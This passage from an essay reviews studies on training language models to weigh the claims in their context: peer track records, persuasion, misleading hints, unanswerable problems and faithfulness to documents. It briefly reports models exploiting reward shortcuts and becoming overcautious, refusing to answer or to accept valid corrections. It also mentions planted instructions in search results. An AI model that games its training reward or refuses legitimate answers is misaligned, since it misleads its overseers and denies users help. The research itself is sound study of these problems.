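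Labels also apply to whole documents. The discharge note would deserve a high rating, and the advice about milk would get the same rating. A model trained to follow labels gets no practice in noticing one bad line in a good document.

### Learning from a source's record

A model could instead work out which sources to trust from what each got right before. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that answer questions after seeing the answers of other models, called peers. The models also see five earlier rounds of questions and answers.

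The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a correct final answer. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, so following the peer with the better record would have been a perfect strategy. Qwen 2.5-3B reached 86.5% on mathematics problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers in the final round, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, whereas it should have collapsed if the model relied on records. The percentages are all multiples of 1/37, so the test probably had 37 problems, which would make the difference two problems.

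Zhou and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model relied on "superficial cues" in the current round. That seems too harsh where the peers show their work, because a reader who can see which argument is sound should follow it, whatever the speaker's record. The model also did better with the swapped peers than the 64.9% it reached alone after training. It is more worrying that when both peers were wrong in the final round, accuracy fell to 48.7%, well below what the model could do without them.

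Their remedy splits the task into two steps. The model first reads only the history, writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one. It then gets the new question, the peers' answers and the profiles, but not the history. During training, it earns a separate reward for naming the right peer. Because it can't see the new answers in the first step, it can't base its judgment of the peers on them.

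With this method, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 100% when peers showed their reasoning, and from 73.0% to 81.1% when they gave only answers. But adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy in the answers-only version from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model found shortcuts in the current round.

A perfect score is less impressive when one peer is always right, since the model only has to find that peer and copy the answer. In a harder version of the test, three of the four peers gave wrong answers supported by carefully crafted faulty reasoning. The trained Qwen3-4B went from 78.9% to 90.0% on general knowledge questions. On graduate-level science questions it went from 62.5% to 70.0%, a gain of only three questions on a 40-question test.

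The two-step method gets a model to use its peers' records, so the model can go wrong when those records no longer reflect how reliable the peers are. When the researchers swapped the reliable and unreliable peers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with this method fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that a once-reliable peer may later fail or come under an attacker's control. Most systems would also need a way to keep records, including which earlier answers turned out to be right.

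### Teaching both acceptance and resistance

Training that shows a model only bad information tends to teach it to reject information in general. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) demonstrated this with debates about trivia. Two small models discussed a question, and the software generated several replies at each turn. It scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. Preference training then taught a model to favour the higher-scoring replies.

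The researchers trained some models only on cases where the right reply was to resist persuasion, some only on cases where it was to accept it, and some on an equal mix. They tested the models on new conversations. In half, the other speaker tried to talk the model out of a correct answer, and in the other half, out of a wrong one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Adopted a correct answer | Overall |
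|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance almost eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. It also didn't help the model keep its correct answers, probably because in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. The mixed training improved both abilities.

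To find out how a trained model decides, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when an 8-billion-parameter version would change its answer. They could do so 96% of the time using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. It is encouraging that tone had so little effect, but the result also means that the model judges a claim by the probabilities it already assigns. This protects it against well-known falsehoods but does little against claims it rates as neither likely nor unlikely.

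More recent work finds the same danger in one-sided training. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models step-by-step plans for solving problems and fine-tuned them only on correct solutions that departed from misleading plans. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a misleading plan lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 20 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 6.7 points afterward. But a good plan, which had raised the score by 13.3 points before fine-tuning, lowered it by 3.3 points afterward.

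Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, still training only on bad plans, and report that it partly restored the use of good ones. On the mathematics problems, good plans again helped, by 6.7 points, but the harm from bad ones rose again, to 16.7 points. In a simulated online shop, the benefit of good plans didn't recover, though the model had also become better at shopping without a plan and so had less to gain from one. The training also transferred somewhat to other settings, with the trained models making more useful corrections when working with other models and more often verifying corrupted records in a stored memory.

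The most direct attempt to teach models which context to trust is SCOPE, which Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They wrote four versions of each of 1,000 test questions: with no added context, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint, and with related but irrelevant text. Their main measure is how often the misleading hint turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Even strong models were vulnerable. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 96.0% without a hint to 86.1% with a misleading one.

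For training, they collected other questions that a model could answer alone but got wrong after a misleading hint. They then used preference training to favour the correct solution over the misled one, with equal numbers of examples for each of the four versions. The share of correct answers that a misleading hint overturned fell from 35.0% to 16.3% in Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy in the other three versions didn't fall in either model. Training only on misleading hints made the Llama model much worse at using correct ones.

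A gap in this design is that the training used questions the model could usually answer without help, so a model that ignored every hint would have done well in training. The results on correct hints suggest that the model didn't learn to do this, since ignoring them should have lowered its accuracy. But to teach the model to rely on good evidence, training should also include questions it can answer only by using the text.

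### Reinforcement learning with bad premises

Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally uses problems that have an answer, which can teach a model to always give one. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that such training could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then made competition problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and replaced 10% of the training set with these altered problems. The model earned a reward for solving the ordinary problems and for answering "I don't know" to the altered ones.

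After ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B answered that it didn't know on 1% of the altered problems. After training with the 10% mix, it did so on 73%. The effect extended to factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens live, and the rate on those rose from 1% to 94%. Scores on solvable problems usually fell by 2 points or less, but they fell by 8 points on one competition set.

The factual result is hard to interpret because the solvable problems in the evaluation were all mathematical. We don't know whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could have answered. The training data also had errors: in a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of the altered problems weren't properly unanswerable, and training rewarded the model for giving up on them anyway.

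Refusing is also a poor response when the user could easily supply what is missing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, graded responses in more detail. A model earned 1.0 for asking about the missing information, 0.6 for giving an answer that left it as a variable and 0.3 for abstaining. It lost 0.3 for openly assuming a value and 1.0 for inventing one without saying so. About 30% of the training problems lacked a premise.

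Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on such problems from 22.8 to 8.7, where higher is better. The graded reward raised it to 51.7, while training the model to say it didn't know raised it to 48.7. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 2.4 points lower than after ordinary training. The advantage over simple refusal is small, and Tong and colleagues used the same categories for the reward and the evaluation, so their study is better evidence that training can undo the damage than that it produces good judgment.

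A missing premise is also an easier problem than a false one, because the model can't finish the calculation without the missing number and has to do something about it. But a model can finish estimating customer retention when a confidence interval is impossible, because the estimate doesn't require using the sample size to check the interval.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) is closer to the situation of a model reading documents. Its 1,300 training questions come with search results that mix useful evidence with wrong summaries, outdated information, planted instructions, and text that could lead the model to refuse when it should answer.

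*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning also rarely produces solutions that a model couldn't already find in many attempts. This may be why the smallest model that Shi and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse altered problems (0% to 1%). The prospects are better for the impossible interval, because models sometimes questioned it unprompted while estimating retention, and training could reinforce that behavior. In the scenarios where they almost never did, a developer might have to begin with worked examples that include the check.

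A developer could build training problems from the investment scenario, using the same wording in every thread. In half of the threads, the analyst's interval would fit the sample and the figure would be close to the truth, while in the rest the interval would be impossible and the figure arbitrary. The reward would depend only on the accuracy of the model's estimate. Since the method and the vocabulary would no longer predict who is right, the model could improve only by using the numbers. It might still learn a shortcut, such as distrusting figures with many decimal places, so some valid intervals would need many digits too. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition worked on kinds of source absent from its training, which is some evidence that the effect of a well-chosen contrast can carry over to new cases.

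### Why faithfulness training pulls the other way

Developers also have good reasons to train models to follow documents. A company that supplies its current price list doesn't want answers from a model's memory of last year's prices. *Context-DPO* (2024) uses preference training on passages that contradict well-known facts, teaching the model to favour the answer that follows the passage. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) also includes contexts that go against common sense among its 10,000 training examples, but a tenth of its data is inconsistent contexts in which the model has to find the useful parts.

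Faithfulness training conflicts directly with training a model to check claims. Suppose the context is the discharge note and the question is what helps an inflamed esophagus. Faithfulness training rewards the answer "cold milk", while training in vigilance penalises it. If both kinds of example have the same wording, they contradict each other, and the model will probably learn the behaviour that more of the examples reward.

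Models seem to have learned to follow instructions to rely only on the context far better than instructions to doubt it. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was told to answer only from the context. When the context contained three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer all 147 times, as instructed, even though it got 83.7% right with no context. For example, it could say which team Colin Kaepernick played for, but not when it was given documents that didn't mention the team. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the prompt told models to prioritise the correct answer and treat the context with scepticism, but Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy still fell from 91.5% without any context to 42.0% with a misleading one.

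Faithful reporting and independent judgment are compatible aims if the request makes clear which one applies. "What does the note recommend?" asks for a faithful report, while "What should this patient do?" asks for the model's own judgment. Training data could pair the same note with both questions and reward a different answer to each. For a summary, the rewarded answer could report the recommendation and add a separate warning. Current faithfulness training usually lacks the second question, so it doesn't teach the model to distinguish reporting a claim from accepting it.

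### A test of success

A model trained on impossible confidence intervals may have learned to check claims or only to spot narrow intervals. To find out which, a developer has to test it on kinds of flaw absent from its training, such as an average outside the reported range or a follow-up appointment dated before the patient's admission. The rest of the test can follow the designs described earlier, with a valid twin for each flawed text, both expert and casual registers, and requests with and without an instruction to look for errors.

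Let $V$ be the share of valid claims that the model asserts or acts on, and $I$ the share of invalid ones. A simple score for the training is

$$(I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}}) - (V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}})$$

The table applies it to three imaginary models that started out the same.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Familiar flaws accepted | New flaws accepted | Score on new flaws |
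|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 70% | 70% | |
| Learned a list of flaws | 88% | 10% | 66% | 2 |
| Learned general distrust | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Learned to check | 88% | 15% | 30% | 38 |

The model that learned a list of flaws looks best when tested on familiar ones, and only tests on new flaws show that it can't do much else. The model with general distrust accepts as few new flaws as the model that learned to check, so distinguishing those two requires testing them on valid claims.

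The score needs a limit on how far a model's trust in valid claims may fall. A model whose trust fell from 90% to 70% on valid claims and from 70% to 10% on new flaws would score 40, slightly more than the best model in the table, while rejecting far more sound information.

That limit has to be strict, because most real texts are valid. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 claims that a model reads are valid and 50 have a new kind of flaw. The model that learned to check accepts 20 fewer invalid claims and 19 fewer valid ones than it did before training. The model with general distrust also accepts 20 fewer invalid claims, but it accepts 380 fewer valid ones. Even the model that checks is much better than before only if accepting an invalid claim does much more harm than rejecting a valid one, as it can when the claim is about a drug dose.
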